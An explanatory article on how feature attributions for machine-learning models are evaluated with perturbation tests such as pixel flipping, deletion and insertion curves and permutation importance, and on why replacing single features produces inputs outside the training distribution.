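# Testing feature attributions by changing single inputs, and why the altered inputs leave the training distribution

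## Feature attributions and the idea of testing them by changing the input

A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. A doctor may use these scores to see why a model rates a patient as high-risk, and a bank may use them to tell an applicant what counted against the loan. Researchers most often test the scores by altering the highest-scoring features and measuring how far the model's output or accuracy falls. This test is easy to run and intuitive, but features in real data depend on one another, so changing one while leaving the rest alone can produce an input unlike anything in the training data.

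### Models, features and attributions

A trained model here is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a number $f(x)$. Training adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs are close to the known answers in a large set of examples, called the training data. The quantity the model should predict is the target.

A feature is one component of the input. For an image classifier, each pixel is a feature. The neural network ResNet-18, for instance, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and $f(x)$ can stand for its score for any one of them, such as a breed of dog. An attribution assigns a number to every pixel, and software usually displays the numbers as a heat map over the picture. It is reassuring if the map highlights the animal, but a highlighted empty corner is a reason to look closer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) recalls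 a case in which attribution methods helped researchers notice that a watermark in the images was misleadingly correlated with the class.

A clinical risk model works on a table, with one row per patient and one column per feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, built one from the records of 25,535 people in a US health survey, to predict death within five years. It had four features: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI) on purpose, for a reason that comes up below. The model was linear, which means that $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_4 x_4 + b$, and for a linear model one natural attribution is

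$$\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of feature $j$ in the population. With invented numbers: if each year of age adds 0.08 to the risk score and the average age is 50, the age of a 70-year-old patient receives a score of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. This is a local attribution, because it belongs to one patient. A global attribution gives each feature a single score for the model as a whole.

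A deep network has no such short list of coefficients, so researchers have invented dozens of other ways to score features. Most of these methods belong to a few families.

- Gradient methods compute how steeply the output rises or falls with a tiny change in each feature. Some variants average that slope over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) or along a straight line from a reference input (Integrated Gradients).
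- Removal-based methods overwrite a feature, or a patch of pixels, and score it by the change in the output.
- Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, borrow a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint profit: they reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each with the average change in the output at the moment it arrives.
- Local linear methods, above all LIME, generate many altered copies of the input, fit a simple linear model to the outputs of $f$ on those copies, and use its coefficients as scores.

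Of the methods named here, only the plain gradient, without averaging, is computed only at the original input. The others evaluate the model or its gradient on altered inputs, so much of what applies to the tests also applies to the attributions.

### Why the scores need checking

Different methods often give different answers about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work, and 21 of them had often run into such conflicts. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the eleven highest-scoring words from each method, and most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of those words in the same position. On photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had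 a rank correlation of 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

LIME and a version of SHAP agreed more closely on the same kind of photographs when the images were cut into larger regions instead of single pixels, reaching a rank correlation of 0.90. In medical studies, agreement varies. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports that SHAP and LIME picked the same top three features (the heart's ejection fraction, diabetes and age), with nearly equal scores for the first two. For models that stage hepatitis C, *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports that the two methods shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the disease stage. In a diabetes study, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes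 prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of three methods was 0.11. Even when LIME and SHAP agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods work by altering inputs and can share the errors this causes.

Some of the conflict arises because methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) names two sources of conflict: how a method divides the credit when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and how it treats correlated features. The settings of a single method can also affect its scores. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, points out that a method that compares the input with a constant reference value tends to give low scores to regions that already have that value, even if they are important. For example, a method that removes regions by making them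 black has no effect on a region that is already black.

Users have little basis for choosing between two conflicting lists. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the more recent method or the one with better-documented software, and about a third had no clear way to decide.

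Real data do not come with correct attribution scores to compare against. We can check a prediction of death within five years by waiting five years, but there is no record of how much blood pressure actually contributed to the model's output. Haufe and colleagues note that studies on real data fall back on human judgement or on measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model does. If a model exploits a pattern that no expert knows about, human judges may reject a correct attribution.

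### The reasoning behind a perturbation test

Perturbation tests check an attribution against the model's own behaviour, so they don't need a known correct answer. Altering a feature should change the output if the model relies on that feature, and should otherwise change it little or not at all. A good attribution should therefore give high scores to the features whose alteration has large effects. According to Haufe and colleagues, this is the most widely adopted way to make faithfulness measurable.

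To run such a test, one starts from an original input $x$ and chooses a feature $j$. The remaining features, written $x_{-j}$, keep their values. A replacement rule supplies a new value for $x_j$, and the result is a surrogate input, $\tilde{x}$, which stands in for "the original input without feature $j$". The measured effect is

$$\Delta_j(x) = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}).$$

This example applies the notation to an imaginary patient in the mortality model. The replacement rule is to use the population average, which is 125.

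| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | original input | age 70, income ratio 1.5, blood pressure 150, waist 102 cm |
| $x_j$ | value of the chosen feature | blood pressure 150 |
| $x_{-j}$ | remaining features | age 70, income ratio 1.5, waist 102 cm |
| $\tilde{x}$ | surrogate input | age 70, income ratio 1.5, blood pressure 125, waist 102 cm |

Many tests change a whole set of features at once, and some measure accuracy over a dataset instead of the output for one input, but the logic is the same. The replacement values might be zero, the average, a blurred version of the surrounding pixels or a random draw.

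A feature can matter even if changing it alone has no effect on the output, because another feature may be enough to keep it the same. For example, let $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and let both features equal 1. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

The opposite inference, that a feature matters because the output changed, may also be wrong. A trained model needs a number for every feature, so we can't simply leave one out. The test therefore measures how $f$ responds to a different input, $\tilde{x}$, and we use the result to infer how $f$ processes $x$. Whether this is reasonable depends on what kind of input $\tilde{x}$ is, and therefore on how the features are related in the data.

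### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

Height and weight show the relevant distinctions. Suppose that 100 adults fall into the groups below (the numbers are invented).

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Medium height | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Tall | 0 | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| All | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The nine inner cells are the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of height and weight. The training distribution is the joint distribution of all the features, from which the training data came. The bottom row is the marginal distribution of weight, $p(x_j)$, which ignores height. In this row, 30 percent of people are light. A single inner row, rescaled to add up to one, is a conditional distribution, $p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$. For example, among tall people, nobody is light, 37 percent are medium weight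 and 63 percent are heavy.

For a tall, heavy person, marginal replacement draws a new weight at random from the bottom row, and three times in ten it produces somebody tall and light, a combination that the table does not contain. Conditional replacement draws from the row for tall people, so it never produces that combination. The chapter *Permutation Feature Importance*, in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of a person two metres tall who weighs 30 kg. The same chapter warns that drawing from the conditional distribution is even harder than the model's own prediction task. The difficulty is clear with images, where the draw depends on thousands of pixels instead of one height.

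Shapley methods involve the same choice, since they have to fill in values for the features they have not yet revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. For a linear model, the marginal version gives exactly the formula $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ from above. The conditional version can give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. When Chen and colleagues included BMI in the list of features to score, it received a share of the credit for the mortality predictions, although the model did not use it. BMI correlates with features that the model does use, so knowing it changes the output one should expect.

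### Three questions that a test might answer

Whether BMI deserved that credit depends on what somebody wanted to know, and "does this feature matter?" can mean at least three things.

It can be a question about which inputs the mathematical function $f$ depends on. The function depends on feature $j$ if changing $x_j$ changes the output for at least one combination of values of the other features, even a combination that could never occur. In this sense, the mortality model does not depend on BMI.

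It can also mean what the model relies on for the data it receives. For example, a model might predict risk from height alone, except that it adds a penalty for anyone over 190 cm who weighs less than 35 kg. The function depends on weight, but if no such person ever appears in the data, removing the penalty would leave every patient's prediction unchanged. An answer to this question therefore has to refer to the training distribution as well as to $f$.

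Finally, someone may want to know which features are related to the target. This is a question about patients or genes, and the model is only a tool for studying them. A feature can be related to the target without the model using it. A model can also use a feature that is unrelated to the target to cancel out noise in another feature (a suppressor variable). In the mortality model, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death, which describes the fitted function but is a poor basis for medical advice. The data also don't determine which features a model will use. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, at least one of the top three SHAP features differed.

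People who ask for attributions may want any of these. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve everyone. In their examples, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of the features the model uses, while a physician wants to know whether a clinical model depends on features with no biological relevance.

The design of a test can decide in advance which question it answers. Chen and colleagues showed this with two experiments. In one, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by marginal or by conditional Shapley values, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting feature $j$ to its average lowers the output by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the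 marginal Shapley value. The test is still the right one for an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's score.

The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The team picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, and trained a linear model that gives many features a weight of zero. They then counted how many of the 40 genes each ranking recovered. The conditional version could still give a nonzero attribution to a gene that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated one, and this time the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

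## How the tests are run, from pixel flipping to permutation

In the loan experiment described above, Chen and colleagues set the top-ranked features to their averages one after another and recorded how the predicted risk fell. Most perturbation tests follow the same pattern. They differ in how many features they alter at once, in what order, what they put in place of the old values and which output they record. A function small enough to work out by hand shows how much these choices matter:

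$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 0x_4.$$

The original input is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which gives an output of 6, and the replacement rule is to set a feature to 0.

### One feature at a time, or several in a row

The simplest test measures the effect $\Delta_j$ of altering each feature separately, restoring it before altering the next. Here the four effects are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an attribution does well if its scores match them, or at least come in the same order. The test works badly when features can substitute for each other, as in the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example above, where altering either feature alone has no effect. Images contain many such features, since a pixel's neighbours usually reveal its approximate colour.

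Most tests on images therefore remove features cumulatively. They sort the features by attributed score, then alter them one at a time from the top down, leaving each one altered. The ranking stays fixed because the test does not recompute the attribution after each removal. The resulting outputs can be plotted as a curve. If an attribution ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4, the outputs are 6, 3, 1, 0, 0. The reverse order gives 6, 6, 5, 3, 0.

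A good attribution makes the output fall early when a test removes the most important features first, and keeps it high for as long as possible when the test removes the least important first. The series 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 could therefore come from a correct attribution in a test that starts from the bottom of the ranking, or from a completely backward attribution in a test that starts from the top.

It often makes sense to run the test in both directions, particularly if it stops early. Two removals from the top don't show whether the attribution put features 3 and 4 in the right order, and two removals from the bottom don't show whether it put features 1 and 2 in the right order. If both runs continue to the end, though, the second adds nothing for a purely additive function like this one, because the outputs after removing complementary sets of features always add up to 6. For example, removing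 features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1, and removing features 3 and 4 leaves 5. This relation fails in a network where features interact, so the two directions provide separate information.

### Pixel flipping and the area over the perturbation curve

In 2015, Sebastian Bach and colleagues used an early form of the cumulative test, called pixel flipping, on binary inputs, where a pixel has only one other value to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs, where the tester has to choose the replacement value.

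Their procedure ranks regions of the image, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, by attributed importance and alters one region per step:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k),$$

where $g$ overwrites the pixels of the region with random noise. *Area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is the average drop in the output along the way:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle.$$

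The angle brackets stand for the average over a set of images. In the four-feature example, the correct order gives drops of 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4.0. The reverse order gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, with a mean of 2.0. A random order would average 3.0, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether 4.0 is a good score. (It is the highest possible for this function.)

Samek and colleagues also ran the test from the bottom of the ranking and took the area between the two curves:

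$$\frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}) \right) \right\rangle.$$

For the correct attribution in our example, the gaps are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, with a mean of 2.0.

Samek and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation outperformed two older kinds of heat map on three large collections of photographs. This method, which several of them had helped to invent, passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) later used the test score to compare heat maps for a network that recognises diseased leaves, and *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (2021) applied it to explanations built from whole segments of a picture.

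The user chooses how far down the ranking to go. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) followed the original test and masked at most 15 percent of the pixels. They wanted to limit the influence of out-of-distribution inputs, since each removal moves an image further from the training data. With this cap, the test covers only one end of the ranking.

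The size of the removed regions also affects the result. Gevaert and colleagues point out that an attribution picking out a few pixels with a large effect on the network can do well when the test removes single pixels but badly when it removes segments. They used a variant with about 100 segments per image, which also needs far fewer model evaluations.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the versions most widely used today in *RISE*, along with an attribution method of that name. They wanted to avoid human judgement, which can reject a correct attribution. For example, if a classifier relies on the road to detect a car, a heat map that correctly highlights the road would still score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car.

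Let $m^{(k)}$ be a mask with a 1 for each of the $k$ highest-scoring features and a 0 for the rest, and let $x_0$ be a reference input that holds the replacement values. The surrogate inputs at step $k$ are

$$x^{(k)}_{\text{del}} = x \odot (1 - m^{(k)}) + x_0 \odot m^{(k)}, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}} = x \odot m^{(k)} + x_0 \odot (1 - m^{(k)}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Deletion starts from the original image and overwrites the top-ranked pixels first. Insertion starts from the reference image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. In both cases one plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels altered or restored, and the score is the area under the curve. A good attribution has a small area under deletion and a large one under insertion.

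In the four-feature example, dividing the outputs by 6 makes the curve run from 1 to 0, and straight lines join the points. The area under the curve is 0.29 for the correct order, 0.71 for the reverse order, and 0.50 on average for a random order.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) calculates the area differently, as the plain average of the outputs after each removal, without the starting point. This changes 0.29 to 0.17 and 0.71 to 0.58. The difference is negligible when the test removes the 50,176 pixels of a standard 224 × 224 image one by one, but with 20 groups of features it is still 0.025 for a curve that runs from 1 to 0. Within a study, all attributions shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same convention.

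Whether insertion is an independent test depends on the reference input. With the same replacement values, inserting the most important features first produces the same surrogate inputs as deleting the least important first, in reverse order. In our example, insertion gives 0, 3, 5, 6, 6, the reverse of the deletion series 6, 6, 5, 3, 0.

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided this overlap by using different replacement rules. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because pixels restored to a blank canvas form a shape with sharp edges, and the classifier might label an oval patch a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour. Blurring small regions had little effect, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. They described the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". That is an odd criterion for a test of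 explanations, since a grey patch can lower the output by removing information or by confusing the network.

Researchers disagree about which of the two curves deserves more weight. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same argument and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. The argument is reasonable, but both papers introduced attribution methods that did better on deletion. In an insertion test on 2,000 photographs, RISE scored 0.546 and the method introduced in *Look at the Variance!* scored 0.370. The shape of the heat maps may be part of the reason, since *Making Sense of Dependence* found that sharper maps improve deletion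 scores and more spread-out maps improve insertion scores.

Studies also differ in how many pixels they alter and which output they record. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most researchers alter every pixel, but some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 percent. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) plots accuracy over a whole validation set instead of the probability for one image. Gevaert and colleagues record the raw class score, before the network converts it into a probability. This score can stay almost unchanged while another class overtakes it, so they also count how many top-ranked features they must remove before the predicted class changes.

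### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text classifiers, Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed a pair of tests in 2020 that examine a single set of words instead of a full curve. Let $R$ be the words that an explanation marks as important. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone}).$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation marks only the word "superb". Without that word, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With that word alone, the probability is 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.06. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The sufficiency score is easy to misread because its name sounds as if higher is better.

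Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are single points on the curves above. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the most important features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. If the explanation of our four-feature function marks features 1 and 2 as most important, comprehensiveness is 6 − 1 = 5 and sufficiency is 6 − 5 = 1.

An attribution gives every word a score, so the user has to decide how many words belong in $R$. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent and averaged the results. The user also has to choose between deleting words, which shortens the text and puts distant words next to each other, and replacing them with a padding or mask token. Either way, a one-word review is a strange input, and sufficiency depends on how the model handles such fragments.

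### Tests that use the sizes of the scores

Deletion and insertion depend only on how the attribution ranks the features, so the attributions (3, 2, 1, 0) and (10, 2, 1, 0) get identical results, although the second greatly exaggerates feature 1. Other tests compare the scores themselves with the changes in the model's output.

Sensitivity-n, which Marco Ancona and colleagues introduced in 2018, draws many random sets $S$ of $n$ features. For each set, it compares the sum of the scores with the drop in the output after altering all the features in the set:

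$$\text{Sens}_n = \underset{|S| = n}{\text{corr}} \left( \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j, \; f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_S) \right).$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\tilde{x}_S$ is the surrogate input. A correlation of 1 is ideal. Faithfulness correlation, which Umang Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020, is essentially the same calculation with one chosen set size and replacement value.

Gevaert and colleagues drew 100 sets of pixels per image. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100 draws are a very small sample for a large photograph. They therefore added a variant that draws sets of segments.

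Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the correlation with a squared error and allows any kind of change, not only removal. If $I$ is a random list of changes, one for each feature, then

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I \left[ \left( \beta \sum_j I_j \phi_j - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right].$$

The factor $\beta$ rescales the scores to fit the output changes as closely as possible, so that a method is not penalized just because its scores are in different units. The best possible result is zero. The user chooses the distribution of $I$, and this choice strongly affects what the test measures. Gevaert and colleagues used two versions, each with 1,000 draws. In one, $x - I$ is an image of pure noise around zero. In the other, $I$ removes a randomly placed square, because removing single pixels takes away little information when their neighbours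 are intact.

A third option is to include the attribution sizes in the deletion curve. Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), from 2024, compares the fraction of the output that remains after each removal with the fraction of the total attribution that remains. It adds the absolute difference to the deletion curve as a penalty, so a lower score is still better.

The table applies these tests to three attributions of the four-feature function. The correlation and infidelity columns alter one feature at a time.

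| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Area under deletion curve | Mean drop | Correlation | Infidelity | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.29 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.29 |
| (10, 2, 1, 0) | 0.29 | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.71 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 3.21 | 0.88 |

All the tests reject the backward attribution, but only the last three detect the exaggeration. Detecting it is useful when the sizes of the attributions matter, for example when someone reports that age contributed twice as much as blood pressure. Someone who wants to show a doctor the five most relevant measurements needs only the ranking.

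### Permutation importance

Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. One first measures the model's error on data that it did not train on. One then shuffles the values of feature $j$ among the rows, leaves the other columns alone and measures the error again:

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{error}\left(f, D^{(j,k)}\right) - \text{error}(f, D).$$

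$D$ is the original dataset and $D^{(j,k)}$ is the version after the $k$-th shuffle. Repeating the shuffle $K$ times and averaging the results reduces the influence of chance. Shuffling is marginal replacement in the sense of the previous section.

The error measure affects how far apart the importances are. Suppose the target equals $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ exactly, the model has learned this function, and every feature has a variance of 1. With squared error, shuffling feature $j$ raises the error by $2\beta_j^2$, where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient, so the four importances are 18, 8, 2 and 0. Feature 1 looks nine times as important as feature 3, although its coefficient is only three times as large.

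Permutation importance can serve as an explanation, because it gives each feature a global score, and it can also be used to check another explanation. For example, if somebody ranks a table's columns by their average SHAP values, shuffling the top-ranked columns should reduce accuracy more than shuffling the others. Checking permutation importance this way would be circular, because a ranking based on the effect of shuffling will naturally do well in a test that shuffles.

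Several columns can be shuffled together or separately. Shuffling them together, so that each row's values for the group move as a unit, keeps the relationships within the group, such as that between height and weight, and breaks only those with the remaining columns. Shuffling each column separately also breaks the relationships within the group.

### The usual replacement rules

The table lists the usual options with their main drawbacks.

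| Replacement rule | Typical use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | images, tables | may be an extreme or impossible value |
| Mean of the dataset | images, tables | hardly changes a feature that is already near the mean |
| Random noise | images | adds fine-grained contrast that photographs lack |
| Blur | images | may leave much of the information in place |
| Padding or mask token, or cutting the word out | text | produces ungrammatical or fragmentary text |
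| Value from another row (marginal replacement) | tables | ignores the other features of the same row |
| Draw given the other features (conditional replacement) | tables, images, text | requires a good model of the data |

For images, "zero" means black in raw pixel values, but in the standardised values that many networks receive, it means the average colour of the dataset. Some fields have their own neutral references. Sarpong and Commey mention paraphrases of a sentence and protein sequences.

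Even for the four-feature function, the replacement rule can change which feature ranks highest. Suppose that feature 1 has an average of 0.9 and feature 2 an average of 0. Replacing each feature with zero lowers the output by 3 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. Replacing each with its average lowers the output by 0.3 and 2, so feature 2 looks more important. Both results are valid, because the first measures the change in output compared with zero and the second measures the change compared with the average case. On real networks, the replacement rule can also change how attribution methods rank against each other.

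### Current use

Papers that propose new attribution methods still rely on these tests, including four from 2026 that cover different kinds of model. Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce heat maps for image classifiers. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues) presents a method for models that answer questions about pictures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) modifies Integrated Gradients so that it reveals the coarse structure of an image before the detail. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo) presents heat maps that also mark evidence against a class.

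| Study | Main test | Replacement rule | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schinagl and colleagues | deletion and insertion | black, average colour and blur, with results averaged over all three | accuracy curves in both directions, MAS, comparison with object outlines |
| Yuan and colleagues | deletion and insertion, in up to 20 groups of tokens | blur for image regions, padding token for words | MAS |
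| Kim and colleagues | insertion, deletion and their difference | average colour in an additional retraining test | retraining, a test designed to limit mask leakage, comparison with object locations |
| Su and Luo | removal of 196 image patches one by one, in both directions | zero | comparison with object locations, significance tests |

In a retraining test, researchers train the model again on the altered images. Mask leakage is information about the class that comes from the positions of the removed pixels.

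Yuan and colleagues use the deletion test to define a faithful attribution as one where removing higher-ranked tokens should make the model's original response become unlikely more rapidly. They generate one response per question and keep it fixed, then blur parts of the picture, overwrite words of the question, and measure the probability the model still assigns to that response. When the test altered both words and image regions, their method improved the average insertion score by 7.1 percent and the average deletion score by 18.0 percent compared with seven earlier methods on six sets of visual questions.

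Their scoring forces the deletion curve to fall or stay level, so it does not register a rise when removing a token makes the response more likely. This makes the curves tidier but discards useful information. A rise may mean that the token was making the response less likely, or that the model reacts unpredictably to altered inputs.

Schinagl and colleagues train their network to produce rankings that score well on deletion and insertion, so its good results on those two tests partly follow from how it was trained. They warn that training on individual pixels would allow the network to exploit fine-grained artefacts in the altered images, so they altered larger regions during training and varied the size and position of the grid. They also list sensitivity to the reference image among the known shortcomings of the tests. On one standard classifier, their method beat the best earlier method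 on deletion, with an area of 0.138 against 0.142, but trailed it on insertion, with 0.611 against 0.638. Three extra rounds of optimisation on each test image put the new method ahead on both.

Another of their checks multiplies each image by its heat map, which darkens the parts with low scores, and counts how often the classifier becomes more confident. This happened for 37 percent of the images with the new method and 46 percent with the best earlier one. The count does not show whether confidence rose because the heat map removed distracting background, which is the usual interpretation, or because the darkened images are unlike the photographs in the training data.

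Among the additional checks, accuracy curves and MAS still alter the input, so they would share any error that the alteration causes. Comparing heat maps with the location of the object avoids altered inputs, but it assumes that a classifier relies on the same parts of an image as a person would, an assumption that Petsiuk and colleagues rejected.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how the same experiment is summarised. Su and Luo score an attribution by the area under the least-important-first curve minus the area under the most-important-first curve. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method beat the runner-up on this difference by 0.382 to 0.369, although the runner-up had a slightly better most-important-first curve. Kim and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and suggest that this cancels the bias from altering images. The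 bias cancels only if it adds the same amount to both scores, which it may not, because the two curves are computed on different images. For one of their networks, which recognises breeds of cats and dogs, one earlier method had the best deletion score, another had the best difference, and the new method came first only on the insertion score.

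## Why changing one feature takes an input out of the training distribution

The bias that altered inputs add to a perturbation test depends on how far those inputs lie from the training data. For marginal replacement, probability theory gives an exact measure of this distance. The measure depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model and attribution.

### What marginal replacement does to the data

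Suppose that the rows of a table come from the training distribution $p(x)$. By the product rule, the probability of a row is

$$p(x) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) \, p(x_{-j}).$$

Marginal replacement uses $p(x_j)$ in place of $p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$, so the surrogate inputs follow a different distribution:

$$q(x) = p(x_j) \, p(x_{-j}).$$

Each column keeps its original distribution of values, so checking one column at a time would reveal nothing wrong. Only the link between feature $j$ and the other features is lost. In the earlier table of 100 adults, nobody is both tall and light, but shuffling the weights makes about 9 percent of the surrogate adults (30 percent of 30 percent) both tall and light.

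A standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p} \left[ \ln \frac{p(x)}{p(x_j) \, p(x_{-j})} \right] = I(X_j; X_{-j}).$$

The quantity on the right is the mutual information between feature $j$ and the other features, which is how much knowing them reduces the uncertainty about feature $j$. *MINE* (2018), a paper on estimating mutual information with neural networks, gives the same identity and notes that the quantity is zero for independent variables. The converse also holds, because the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the heights and weights, the mutual information is 0.25 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

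Marginal replacement reproduces the training distribution only if feature $j$ is independent of all the other features taken together. Independence from each other feature separately is not enough. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $x_3$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these features are independent, yet shuffling $x_3$ makes about half the rows impossible.

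### Impossible records

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If half of 1,000 patients are women and 20 of those women are pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy column leaves 20 patients marked as pregnant, but about 10 of them are men. The test gives the model's predictions for these men as much weight as its predictions for pregnant women.

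Altered rows in other tables are similarly absurd. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the examples of people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Images have the same problem. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, splice together pixels from different handwritten digits, as a marginal Shapley calculation does, and get highly unrealistic pictures.

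Many surrogate inputs are improbable but not impossible. When Mase and colleagues shuffled one column in a dataset of body measurements, they got pairs of hip and waist sizes that no one is likely to have. Such a person could exist, though, and they point out that there is no reliable way to say exactly where the range of possible inputs ends. It is therefore useful to measure how unusual an input is.

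### Two correlated features

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution in which both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, taking the correlation into account:

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The probability density is proportional to $e^{-D^2/2}$, so it falls quickly as the distance $D$ grows. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, $D^2$ is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The table shows the effect of changing $x_1$ in the original input $(1, 1)$.

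| Input | $D^2$ at correlation 0.9 | Real inputs that lie farther out | $D^2$ without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 1.05 | 59 percent | 2 |
| (0, 1), with $x_1$ set to its average | 5.26 | 7 percent | 1 |
| (−1, 1), with $x_1$ set to −1 | 20 | 1 in 22,000 | 2 |

The values −1 and 1 are equally ordinary on their own, since each is one standard deviation from the average, but the pair $(-1, 1)$ has a density about 13,000 times lower than $(1, 1)$. A training set of 10,000 rows would contain, on average, less than one row at a point with a density that low, and that row could easily be elsewhere, such as near $(1, -1)$.

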